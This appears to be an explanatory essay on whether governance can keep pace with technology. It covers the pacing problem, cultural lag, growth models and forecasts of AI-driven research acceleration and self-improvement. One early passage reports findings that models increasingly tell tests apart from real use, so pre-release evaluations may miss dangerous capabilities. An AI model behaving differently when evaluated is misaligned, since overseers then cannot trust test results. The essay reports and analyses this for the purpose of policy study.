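# Can governance keep pace with accelerating technology?

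## What does it mean for governance to keep pace?

Technology governance is the body of laws, agencies, treaties, standards, norms and company rules through which a society directs and limits the use of technology. It includes aircraft certification, drug approval, nuclear weapons treaties and, more recently, rules for artificial intelligence (AI). For about a century, sociologists and lawyers have argued that governance changes more slowly than the technology it regulates. AI could widen this gap, because systems that can do research themselves might produce new technologies at ever shorter intervals while parliaments, courts and treaty conferences still work at human speed.

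Technological capability here means what people and machines can do with existing technology, for good or harm. Response lag means the time from the first credible evidence of a danger to a rule or safeguard that works in practice. If a legislature passes a law two years after the first credible evidence, an agency starts inspections in the fifth year, and companies comply only in the eighth, the lag is eight years.

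### Three standards for keeping pace

By the loosest standard, governance keeps pace if it produces rules. AI governance looks active by that standard. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of AI bills that American federal and state legislators have introduced over the last few years. It also reports little agreement worldwide about which practices are best. Most bills never become law, and a law can exist for years without changing what anyone does.

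By a stricter standard, governance keeps pace only if its rules work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies had published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most of this risk management was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. The report also found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform or what risks it will pose in use, and that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected even if a law required testing and every company complied.

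The most demanding standard is that catastrophic risk stays low. Catastrophic risk includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A society with few rules could meet this standard if its technology happened to be benign or its defences were strong. A society could also fail to meet it even though its rules worked as well as before, for example if people tried to misuse a technology more often. If a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts, one gets through when there are 100 attempts a year, and ten get through when there are 1,000.

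Evidence about statutes and compliance therefore bears only indirectly on catastrophic risk. Someone who shows that a regulator was ten years late has shown a long response lag, but still has to show what harm the delay caused.

### The pacing problem and its ancestor

The usual name for the mismatch is the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He added that regulators have traditionally asked whether a product is safe and works as its maker claims, whereas newer technologies raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that fall outside that remit. On his account, part of the gap comes from regulators' narrow mandates, and faster regulation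 under the same mandates would not close that part.

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) makes the stronger claim that technology is accelerating while legal institutions are, if anything, slowing down, with gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulation and very slow courts. As a result, the chapter says, some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under no meaningful oversight. In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Andrew Askland explains how rules become obsolete. Legislators who draft a privacy law describe the technology in front of them, and engineers then move on to practices that the wording does not cover. Askland thinks this does fundamental damage to law, since judges and regulators cannot apply a principle well to facts they misunderstand.

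In 1922 the American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn proposed that changes in "material culture", such as tools, factories and goods, usually come before changes in the laws, customs and institutions that adapt people to them. He called the delay cultural lag. His theory also gave a reason to expect more of it in modern times. *William Fielding Ogburn*, an account of his work, explains that each invention adds to the stock from which people can make new combinations, so inventions tend to accumulate exponentially, while social adjustment takes time.

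Ogburn's example was the American forest. Settlers had good reason to clear land when people were few and trees were plentiful, but Americans kept the habit long after railways, industry and a growing population had made timber scarce. He dated the turn to conservation to the early 1900s and put the lag at a quarter of a century or more. Some of the causes he listed were mundane, such as most state legislatures meeting only every two years. Others were political. Factory workers suffered the accidents, but whole legislatures had to agree on compensation. Germany had had a compensation scheme since 1884, so the remedy was already known, but American states were slow to adopt it.

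Critics have long objected that cultural lag is subjective, because to measure it someone must decide when the change *ought* to have come. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the concept let social scientists take sides while looking impartial, and that it faded along with progressivist social theory, apart from a brief revival when atomic power arrived. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects the hypothesis outright, partly because Ogburn gave no sound way to measure lag and was biased in choosing his cases.

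The objection is a good one, and it is the reason for measuring delay from the first credible evidence of a danger, a date that historians can at least debate using documents. Selection bias is still a concern because the dangers people remember tend to be the ones that regulators were late to address.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Faster lawmaking alone would not solve the problem that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products,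 deployed it, scaled it up and embedded it in economic and social life. Those same steps make it hard to remove. A parliament that could legislate overnight would still have poor information about a technology's effects while it was easy to control.

Collingridge's answer was to favour technologies that remain corrigible, meaning that people can still change course once they find an error, and to keep several technical options open. Many small power stations, for instance, make it easier to change plans than a few enormous ones do. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his work.

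Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in AI policy, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public unprotected in the meantime. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become entrenched. Under the evidence dilemma, a bad rule can become entrenched too, so a short response lag is worth having only if the response is good. Carvão and colleagues share this worry about bad rules and warn that prescriptive mandates can freeze early assumptions into law.

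### A century in ten years

If everything in society sped up together, including thought, debate, elections and court cases, history would follow the same course faster, and acceleration itself would not be a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, then use a thought experiment to show what happens when only some things speed up.

If all the scientific, technological and political developments between 1925 and 2025 had been compressed into the ten years after 1925, physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted around seven months, and astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer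 Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the uneven version of this asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but human learning, conversation and deliberation speed up far less, if at all. They compare it to the real century with its real technology, but with every human awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the usual time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

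Fixed procedures also slow governance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that one possible reason is a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In the compressed century, technology would change as much in those 15 days as it does in 150 days in ours. If a law took five years to draft, pass and enforce, technology would advance from its 1925 level to its 1975 level in that time.

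The thought experiment illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence that such a decade is coming. The paper does forecast one, and that forecast needs separate examination. The paper argues that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with fast progress, not that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall.

### A measure of what a delay costs

A small calculation puts the two speeds on one scale. Let *T* be the doubling time of some measured capability and *L* the response lag, both in months. After one doubling time the capability is 2 times what it was, after two it is 4 times, after three 8 times. A lag of *L* months contains *L*/*T* doublings, so the capability grows during the lag by a factor of

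2^(*L*/*T*).

If capability doubles every 12 months, a lag of 60 months contains five doublings and the factor is 2^5 = 32. If it doubles every 6 months, the same lag contains ten doublings and the factor is 2^10 = 1,024. Halving the doubling time squares the factor. The table also includes a slower doubling time and two shorter lags.

| Response lag | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months |
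|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 30 months | 2.4 | 5.7 | 32 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |

Only the ratio of lag to doubling time matters. An institution with a 60-month lag when capability doubles every 12 months is in the same position as one with a 30-month lag when capability doubles every six months. In this narrow sense, keeping pace means shortening the lag in proportion to the doubling time.

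The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant during the lag. If change is accelerating, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before, the formula underestimates the factor. For example, if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, about six and a half doublings occur in 60 months. The factor is then roughly 96, compared with 32 at a steady rate.

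The measure tracks how much a capability grows, not how dangerous it is. A thousandfold fall in the cost of solar power would be an enormous gain in capability and little threat to anyone, while a modest advance in a more dangerous field might cross an important threshold. The danger depends largely on who holds the new power, what they want and what defences exist. The result also depends on how capability is measured. The computing power behind a series of AI models may grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, while the same models' test scores rise linearly. And because the formula counts only from the first credible evidence, it ignores any growth before anyone noticed the danger, which is the period that the evidence dilemma concerns.

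In a similar exercise in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a gap between what AI systems can do and what developers and institutions can control. They point out that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement. The gap may widen and still leave an adequate margin of safety, or stay constant at a level that is already unsafe. A slow response may not matter if existing restrictions already cover the new capability, or if developers postpone deployment until a safeguard is ready. So a factor of 1,024 describes how much the world may have changed by the time a rule begins to work, but it doesn't show whether anyone is in greater danger.

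### The argument in premises

The case that governance will fail to keep catastrophic risk low depends on four claims. If they all hold, dangers will tend to arrive faster than working safeguards, even if the safety problems of AI itself are solved.

1. Technological capability is accelerating. Under steady exponential growth a five-year lag costs the same factor each time; if doubling times shrink, the same lag costs more with every round.
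2. Greater capability brings greater dangers, including existential ones. Without this premise, late rules might be a nuisance or an injustice, but they would not threaten humanity's survival.
3. Safe AI systems do not remove those dangers. Even systems that reliably pursue their users' aims and keep to the limits set for them would leave open what the users do, and what other technologies the systems help to create.
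4. Institutions do not speed up to match. If they could cut their response lag as fast as doubling times fall, with no loss in the quality of their decisions, the factor would stop growing.

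## Has technological progress been accelerating?

The first premise, that technological capability is accelerating, is true only if doubling times are getting shorter. Fast growth alone does not show that they are. Nobody has a direct measure of technology as a whole, so most people who have looked for a decline in doubling times have used records of population and output going back thousands of years.

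### Why one kind of growth reaches infinity

Let *A* be the level of technology, or of something that stands in for it. Exponential growth follows the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *gA*,

where *g* is a constant growth rate. Hyperbolic growth follows

d*A*/d*t* = *aA*^(1+*b*), with *b* > 0.

Dividing the second equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *aA*^*b*, which rises as *A* rises. Integrating it from a starting level *A*₀ gives

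*A*(*t*) = (*A*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*)^(−1/*b*).

The bracket shrinks steadily to zero at the date *t** = 1/(*abA*₀^*b*), and *A* grows without limit as that date approaches. An exponential curve, by contrast, is finite at every date.

For example, when *b* = 1, the growth rate is proportional to *A*, so each time *A* doubles, its growth rate doubles too and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 200 years. The table compares this with an exponential curve that has the same first doubling.

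| Years from the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic (*b* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 175 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 187.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 200 | 4 | infinite |

Each doubling takes 2^(−*b*) times as long as the one before, so doubling times shrink more slowly when *b* is smaller. The earlier example, in which each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the last, was hyperbolic growth with *b* of about 0.15. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the whole infinite series takes 120 months. On such a path, any fixed response lag eventually exceeds the time left before the series ends.

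No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before *t**, though it may still describe the past well. Growth can also accelerate without ever becoming infinite. If the growth rate rises exponentially with time, rather than with *A*, then *A* grows ever faster but stays finite.

### More people, more ideas

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the hyperbolic equation to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Roodman (2020) explains their reasoning in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, which slows population growth, but people can also copy one another's innovations, so a larger population may grow proportionally faster. In the best fit, *b* was very close to 1 and population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

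The date was partly a joke, but the curve fit population growth well for three decades. It gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual figure was 5.3 billion, and in 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The web article *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000. The formula gives some 205 billion people for the start of 2026, but in October 2026, a month before the predicted date, there are a little over eight billion.

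Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, proposed an economic mechanism for acceleration. Inventing something costs the same however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of a good idea, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas for everyone. For most of history, better technology fed more people but did little to make them richer. Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Kremer tested this on 37 population estimates going back to one million BC. In the simplest regression, population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the growth rate, although the share fell to 62 per cent when he gave more weight to longer periods.

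He also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania from one another. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 their technological order matched their order by land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island nearby died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The ranking is suggestive, but it rests on very few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

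Unlike von Foerster's equation, the fuller version of Kremer's model predicts that population growth will eventually slow. When technology grows faster than population, people become richer, and above a certain income they have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then declined. Biology also limits how fast population can grow. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, population could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility.

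### A smooth curve or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, separated by jumps in the growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three such modes to estimates of world output over two million years. In the May 2000 revision, the fitted doubling times are 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The industry figure is shorter than the roughly 15 years then observed because, in his interpretation, the world was still partway through the transition to industry.

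The model with jumps had an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola, which became infinite in 2004. The comparison somewhat favours the model with jumps, since it has eight adjustable numbers to the hyperbola's three and would nearly always fit better for that reason alone.

Hanson calculates that if another jump comes and resembles the earlier ones, the economy would double in about two weeks. The version in Hanson (2000) gives days instead of weeks. But each forecast extrapolates from only two or three past transitions. Forecasts of the timing are even weaker, because the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting did.

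In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil presented acceleration as a general principle. He argued that each generation of tools helps people build the next one sooner, and that when one technology nears its limits another takes over, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. His evidence included a series of milestones from the first life to the computer, with ever shorter gaps between them. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who had compiled such lists himself, objected that someone has to decide which events count, and that an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, can fit the lists as well. If a compiler picks about the same number of milestones from the last hundred years, the nine hundred before that and the nine thousand before those, the gaps will shrink towards the present whatever the true pace of change.

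### What the oldest data can bear

Estimates of output and population do not depend on anyone's list of milestones, but the early figures are very uncertain. Roodman quotes margins of error for population of plus or minus 1 per cent in 2000, 25 per cent in 1700, 75 per cent in AD 1 and 100 per cent in 10,000 BC. The economist Bradford De Long derived the early output series largely from the population estimates, so they are not independent evidence.

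An error in the estimated population for AD 1 could create the appearance of early acceleration. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.037 per cent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and by 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600, so growth seems to have doubled long before modern industry. If the true population in AD 1 was 50 per cent higher than the estimate, which is well within the margin of error, the two rates become 0.042 and 0.047 per cent, and most of the acceleration disappears. An error of this kind could not explain twentieth-century growth of around 1 or 2 per cent a year. The evidence is therefore strong for a great acceleration around the industrial revolution, but weak for a smooth curve through the previous ten thousand years.

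Roodman's own model adds random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that in some simulated histories an epidemic might delay an invention by centuries. He uses it to estimate *b*, which measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. His preferred estimate for world output since 10,000 BC is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the last. Starting from the level of output in 2019, the median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Under the model, output is practically certain to become infinite eventually.

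Moving all the early figures up or down together shifts the date only to 2043 or 2050. That check does not address errors at single dates, such as the one in AD 1, because it moves every early estimate in the same direction. The choice of data matters more. Including three estimates from before 10,000 BC moves the median date to 2041, or to 2060 if annual figures since 1950 replace figures for every ten years. Using population alone, the median is 2175. The fits to output per person are so poor that the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BC.

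Growth exceeded the model's predictions during the nineteenth century and has fallen further and further below them since 1960. In the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, one participant who had modelled the series conceded that "the data are so bad" that fancy mathematics may give no more insight than a verbal argument.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. His equation leaves out the limited flow of energy from the sun, and when he lets production use up natural resources in a related simulation, output soars and then collapses to zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than it appears from two centuries of fairly steady growth, and could change course in either direction.

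### Two centuries without much acceleration at the frontier

The past two centuries are the best-documented part of the record, and models of accelerating growth fit them worst. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year over the nineteenth century but did not rise comparably in the twentieth. Poorer countries can raise the world average for a while through catch-up growth, but only by adopting existing technology.

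In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked what the statistics should look like if computing were about to set off explosive growth. The answer depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another as relative prices change. If it is greater than one, firms can replace workers with ever cheaper information technology without running into a shortage of labour. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation in which the number of workers is constant, the technology embodied in capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation is constant, because capital accounts for a growing share of production and its owners come to receive nearly all the income.

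Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity came out negative. According to Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, he found that US productivity growth was not accelerating, that the prices of investment goods were not falling faster and faster relative to wages, and that the stock of capital was not rising rapidly relative to output. Capital's share of national income was rising, but only modestly. Accounts of his paper disagree on whether there were six tests or seven, but agree that two came out in favour. According to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, even those two imply that the singularity is more than a century away.

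These tests would detect an acceleration already under way in the economy. They are less suited to predicting one, because a technology can improve for years before it has much effect on national accounts. Nordhaus's data also predate the current generation of AI. Still, the results are evidence against the claim that computing had begun to speed up the whole economy by the mid-2010s.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

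Growth can stay steady while research productivity falls, if research effort grows fast enough to make up for it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern across a range of industries, products and firms. The paper treats growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. The number of researchers was rising substantially while their productivity was falling sharply.

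Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, is a well-known case of falling research productivity. Keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the annual decline in semiconductor research productivity at about 6.8 per cent, a rate at which productivity halves every ten years. Each researcher today adds far more transistors to a chip than one did in 1971, but contributes less to how fast capability doubles, which is the relevant measure for governance.

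Economists describe the relationship with a research equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *δS*^*λ* *A*^*φ*.

Here *S* is research effort and *δ* a constant. The exponent *λ* shows how much extra effort helps: at *λ* = 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas, and below 1 some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent *φ* captures the effect of existing knowledge. It is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, as better instruments do, and negative if the easy discoveries have gone. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

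*δS*^*λ* / *A*^(1−*φ*).

If *φ* = 1, *A* drops out of this expression. A constant number of researchers then produces steady exponential growth, and a rising number produces acceleration. If *φ* > 1, growth accelerates even with a constant number of researchers, and the research equation becomes the hyperbolic one with *b* = *φ* − 1. Kremer rules out *φ* > 1 because growth in rich countries has not kept rising.

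If *φ* < 1, the denominator grows as technology advances. With constant research effort, each doubling of technology then takes 2^(1−*φ*) times as long as the one before. At *φ* = 0, for instance, doublings take 100, 200 and 400 years, the reverse of the hyperbolic series. Growth can stay steady only if the numerator rises as fast as the denominator, which requires

growth rate of *A* = *λ* × (growth rate of *S*) / (1 − *φ*).

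So when *φ* is below 1, steady progress depends on a research effort that never stops growing.

Estimates of *φ* differ widely. Kremer gets 0.4 by combining the long-run population record with modern growth rates. Roodman calculates that an estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the whole US economy corresponds to about −2.1. With that value and *λ* = 1, research effort must grow by 3.1 per cent for every 1 per cent of technological progress to keep technology growing at a constant rate. If effort stopped growing, each doubling of technology would take more than eight times as long as the one before.

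Ideas could have become harder to find throughout history while progress still accelerated, because better technology supported more people to look for them. In Kremer's model, technology sets the size of the population. If land accounts for a third of output, population is proportional to *A*³. If research effort is proportional to population and *λ* = 1, the right-hand side of the research equation is proportional to *A*^(3+*φ*), and growth is hyperbolic whenever *φ* is above −2. Kremer's 0.4 is well above that threshold, while −2.1 is just below it. Roodman lets output feed back into capital and education as well as population, and in his illustrative version the economy cannot settle at a constant level if *φ* is above −9.

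That feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of his colleagues, argues that steady growth since 1880 is what one would expect from models with diminishing returns. It adds that growth could accelerate again if higher output again led to more people. In recent decades research effort has grown faster than population because societies have put a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise forever. AI systems able to do research could supply more research effort without a rise in births, though whether they would is a separate question.

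### Output, single technologies and destructive power

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, whereas humanity's earliest doublings may have taken millennia. Growth has accelerated enormously since those early doublings, though not over the last sixty years. But output measures what people buy, and a governance problem usually begins with a particular technology.

Single technologies can improve far faster than the economy grows. Chip density has doubled about every two years for decades, though the doubling time has not shortened. Hanson observes that processes growing much faster than the economy nearly always slow down as the economy's size limits them, and only very rarely raise the growth rate of the whole economy to their own. A regulator can therefore face a short doubling time in one industry while national productivity figures hardly change.

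Destructive power has followed a different path from economic output. The largest bombs dropped in the Second World War before August 1945 had the force of roughly ten tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes, and a Soviet test in 1961 reached about 50 million. World output grew far less over those sixteen years. No one has tested a larger bomb since, although the world economy has grown many times over. A forecast of the danger based on economic growth would have been far too low before 1945 and would have predicted ever larger explosions after 1961.

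The long-run record only partly supports the premise that technological progress is accelerating. Progress accelerated greatly through the industrial era and the decades after it, but has since been roughly steady in the most advanced economies. Even steady progress can outpace a slow institution. A body that oversees a dangerous technology has to keep up with that particular technology, which does not improve more slowly just because growth in the wider economy has slowed.

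## Would AI speed up technology as a whole?

Technology in the richest economies has advanced at a roughly steady pace for decades, largely because societies kept adding researchers as ideas became harder to find. Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, but a company that has trained an AI model can run as many copies as its computers allow. If AI systems became good enough to replace human researchers, research effort could grow much faster than the human workforce, and discoveries might come faster in many fields at once.

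### A century's progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse quantify this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, using trends up to early 2025. Each year, developers used about 4.5 times as much computing power to train their largest models as they had the year before. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. Together, these trends meant that what the paper calls effective training compute grew more than tenfold a year.

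A developer can use such gains to run more copies of a model instead of building a smarter one. The cost of running a model of fixed ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. The number of AI researchers of a given ability could therefore grow 25-fold each year (10 × 2.5). Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and the paper uses 4 per cent.

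These figures are the basis for the claim that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. The claim compares annual percentage growth. Growing 25-fold is an increase of 2,400 per cent, which is 600 times 4 per cent. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller but still very large ratio. At these rates, AI cognitive labour doubles every 2.6 months and human cognitive labour every 17.7 years, which is about 82 times as long.

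At first this growth makes little difference, because AI contributes so little research. Suppose AI systems do 1 per cent as much research as humans. If their research effort grows 25-fold a year, they do a quarter as much as humans after one year and more than six times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match total human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

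To turn research effort into technological progress, they use a form of the research equation with two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so making progress ten times faster takes about 21.5 times the effort. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year, ten times the usual rate, to hold the new pace. Over ten years the required increase is

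21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620.

A century of progress in a decade therefore needs research effort to rise roughly 600-fold, or about one doubling a year.

Even the paper's conservative scenario goes far beyond that. It assumes that AI matches human research effort only after training runs have stopped growing. Each year after that, algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year and about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the model, that produces more progress than 300 years would at the present rate.

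The model's weak point is that it applies economists' findings about the period from 1930 to 2020, when the effective number of researchers worldwide rose only about 20-fold, to a ten-million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in a footnote that credits Phil Trammell, try a less generous assumption, in which the growth rate of technology rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The same ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent. That is still more than a tenfold acceleration, but this version leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear once that effect is included.

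### When AI improves AI

The conservative scenario does not require AI to speed up its own development, which could make growth faster still. In a software feedback loop, AI systems find better algorithms that improve their ability to do research, then use that ability to find further algorithms, all on the same chips.

A loop of this kind can easily die out. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, went on sale in 1959 and must have saved time for the engineers designing its successor, but photocopiers never improved explosively. The loop continues only if each improvement makes enough further improvement possible. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) express this condition as *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if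 *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less than 1.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the amount it does is proportional to the efficiency of the software. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months. If *r* = 2, the next ones take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 41 months. If *r* = 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If *r* = 0.5, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, so AI can do all of the research and still improve more and more slowly.

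MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates of *r* from several kinds of software, most of them above 1, and think the odds that the loop would accelerate are roughly even. They think it could run for a long time before reaching a ceiling. By a very rough comparison, training a language model takes about 100,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses by adulthood. Matching the brain would take almost 17 doublings of efficiency, and software might eventually do better.

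The estimates of *r* have a serious weakness. Past software gains came while researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, so extra thinking did not produce all of them. If thinking and experiments contribute equally and the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling the thinking increases research by only about 41 per cent, and the loop accelerates only if *r* is above 2. Whether AI can keep speeding itself up without more chips depends heavily on how far good ideas can replace experiments.

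### The work that does not speed up

The same difficulty arises in every field where research includes slow steps. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster but leaves the other 10 per cent unchanged. The fast part now takes 0.9 days and the slow part still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times faster. Even if the fast part took no time at all, the project would be only 10 times faster.

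| Share of the work that stays slow | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 per cent | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 50 | 100 |

A century's progress would fit into a decade only if the slow share of the work were no more than about 9 per cent, assuming the rest became a hundred times faster. The slow share is probably much larger in drug development, where patients have to take a medicine for months before anyone knows whether it works. It may be close to zero in pure mathematics.

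The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links. In their model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so a huge improvement in one does little to make up for slowness in another. Automation still speeds up growth, but gradually, because people still do some of the necessary work and that work limits total output. Thomas Kwa similarly argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck at a software company, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If that other work took half of everyone's time to begin with, output can at most double.

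Some of the bottlenecks are physical. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before they run short of electrical power, probably within a decade. Even with enough power, chip production, a shortage of data or delays inside the hardware could limit training runs. Laboratories also need equipment, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

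MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI labour could plan each experiment very carefully, reuse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. If this halved the time taken by the slow tenth of the 100-day project, the whole project would be 17 times faster instead of 9. They add that AI systems could master many disciplines at once and carry methods from one to another. These are good reasons to think that a smaller share of the work would remain slow than is slow today.

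They also argue that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. This reply is less convincing. Such a decade would be very different from the compressed twentieth century in their thought experiment, which included new drugs, aircraft and bombs. Fields also depend on one another. For example, a better theory of materials has little practical use until an engineer has made and tested the material.

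### Public measurements of AI progress

By one measure, AI progress has accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In January 2026, METR estimated that this "time horizon" had doubled every 196 days over its full series since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

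The measure has since almost run out of tasks that are long enough. METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for its Claude Mythos Preview, but considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check, which makes the newest results especially noisy. The tasks are also tidier than most research, where a scientist often has to work out what the problem is, coordinate with colleagues and wait days for a result.

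Epoch AI, a research institute, has tested for acceleration by fitting eight growth curves to several versions of its data. One version draws a straight line between successive record-setting models, because companies that release models more often can otherwise appear to be improving them faster. The broad conclusions were the same in every version. In data up to December 2025, the best models improved about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The pace has been steady since then, at around 14 or 15 points a year. The public record therefore shows one clear acceleration, in 2024, with no sign in the index that progress has kept accelerating.

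### Inside Anthropic

Public records leave out models that companies use internally before release, and those are the models most likely to be speeding up research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that its Claude models lead. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, with humans still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these estimates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

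If Claude takes on a larger share of the work by doing tasks that were never causing delays, the index can rise steeply while new models improve no faster than before.

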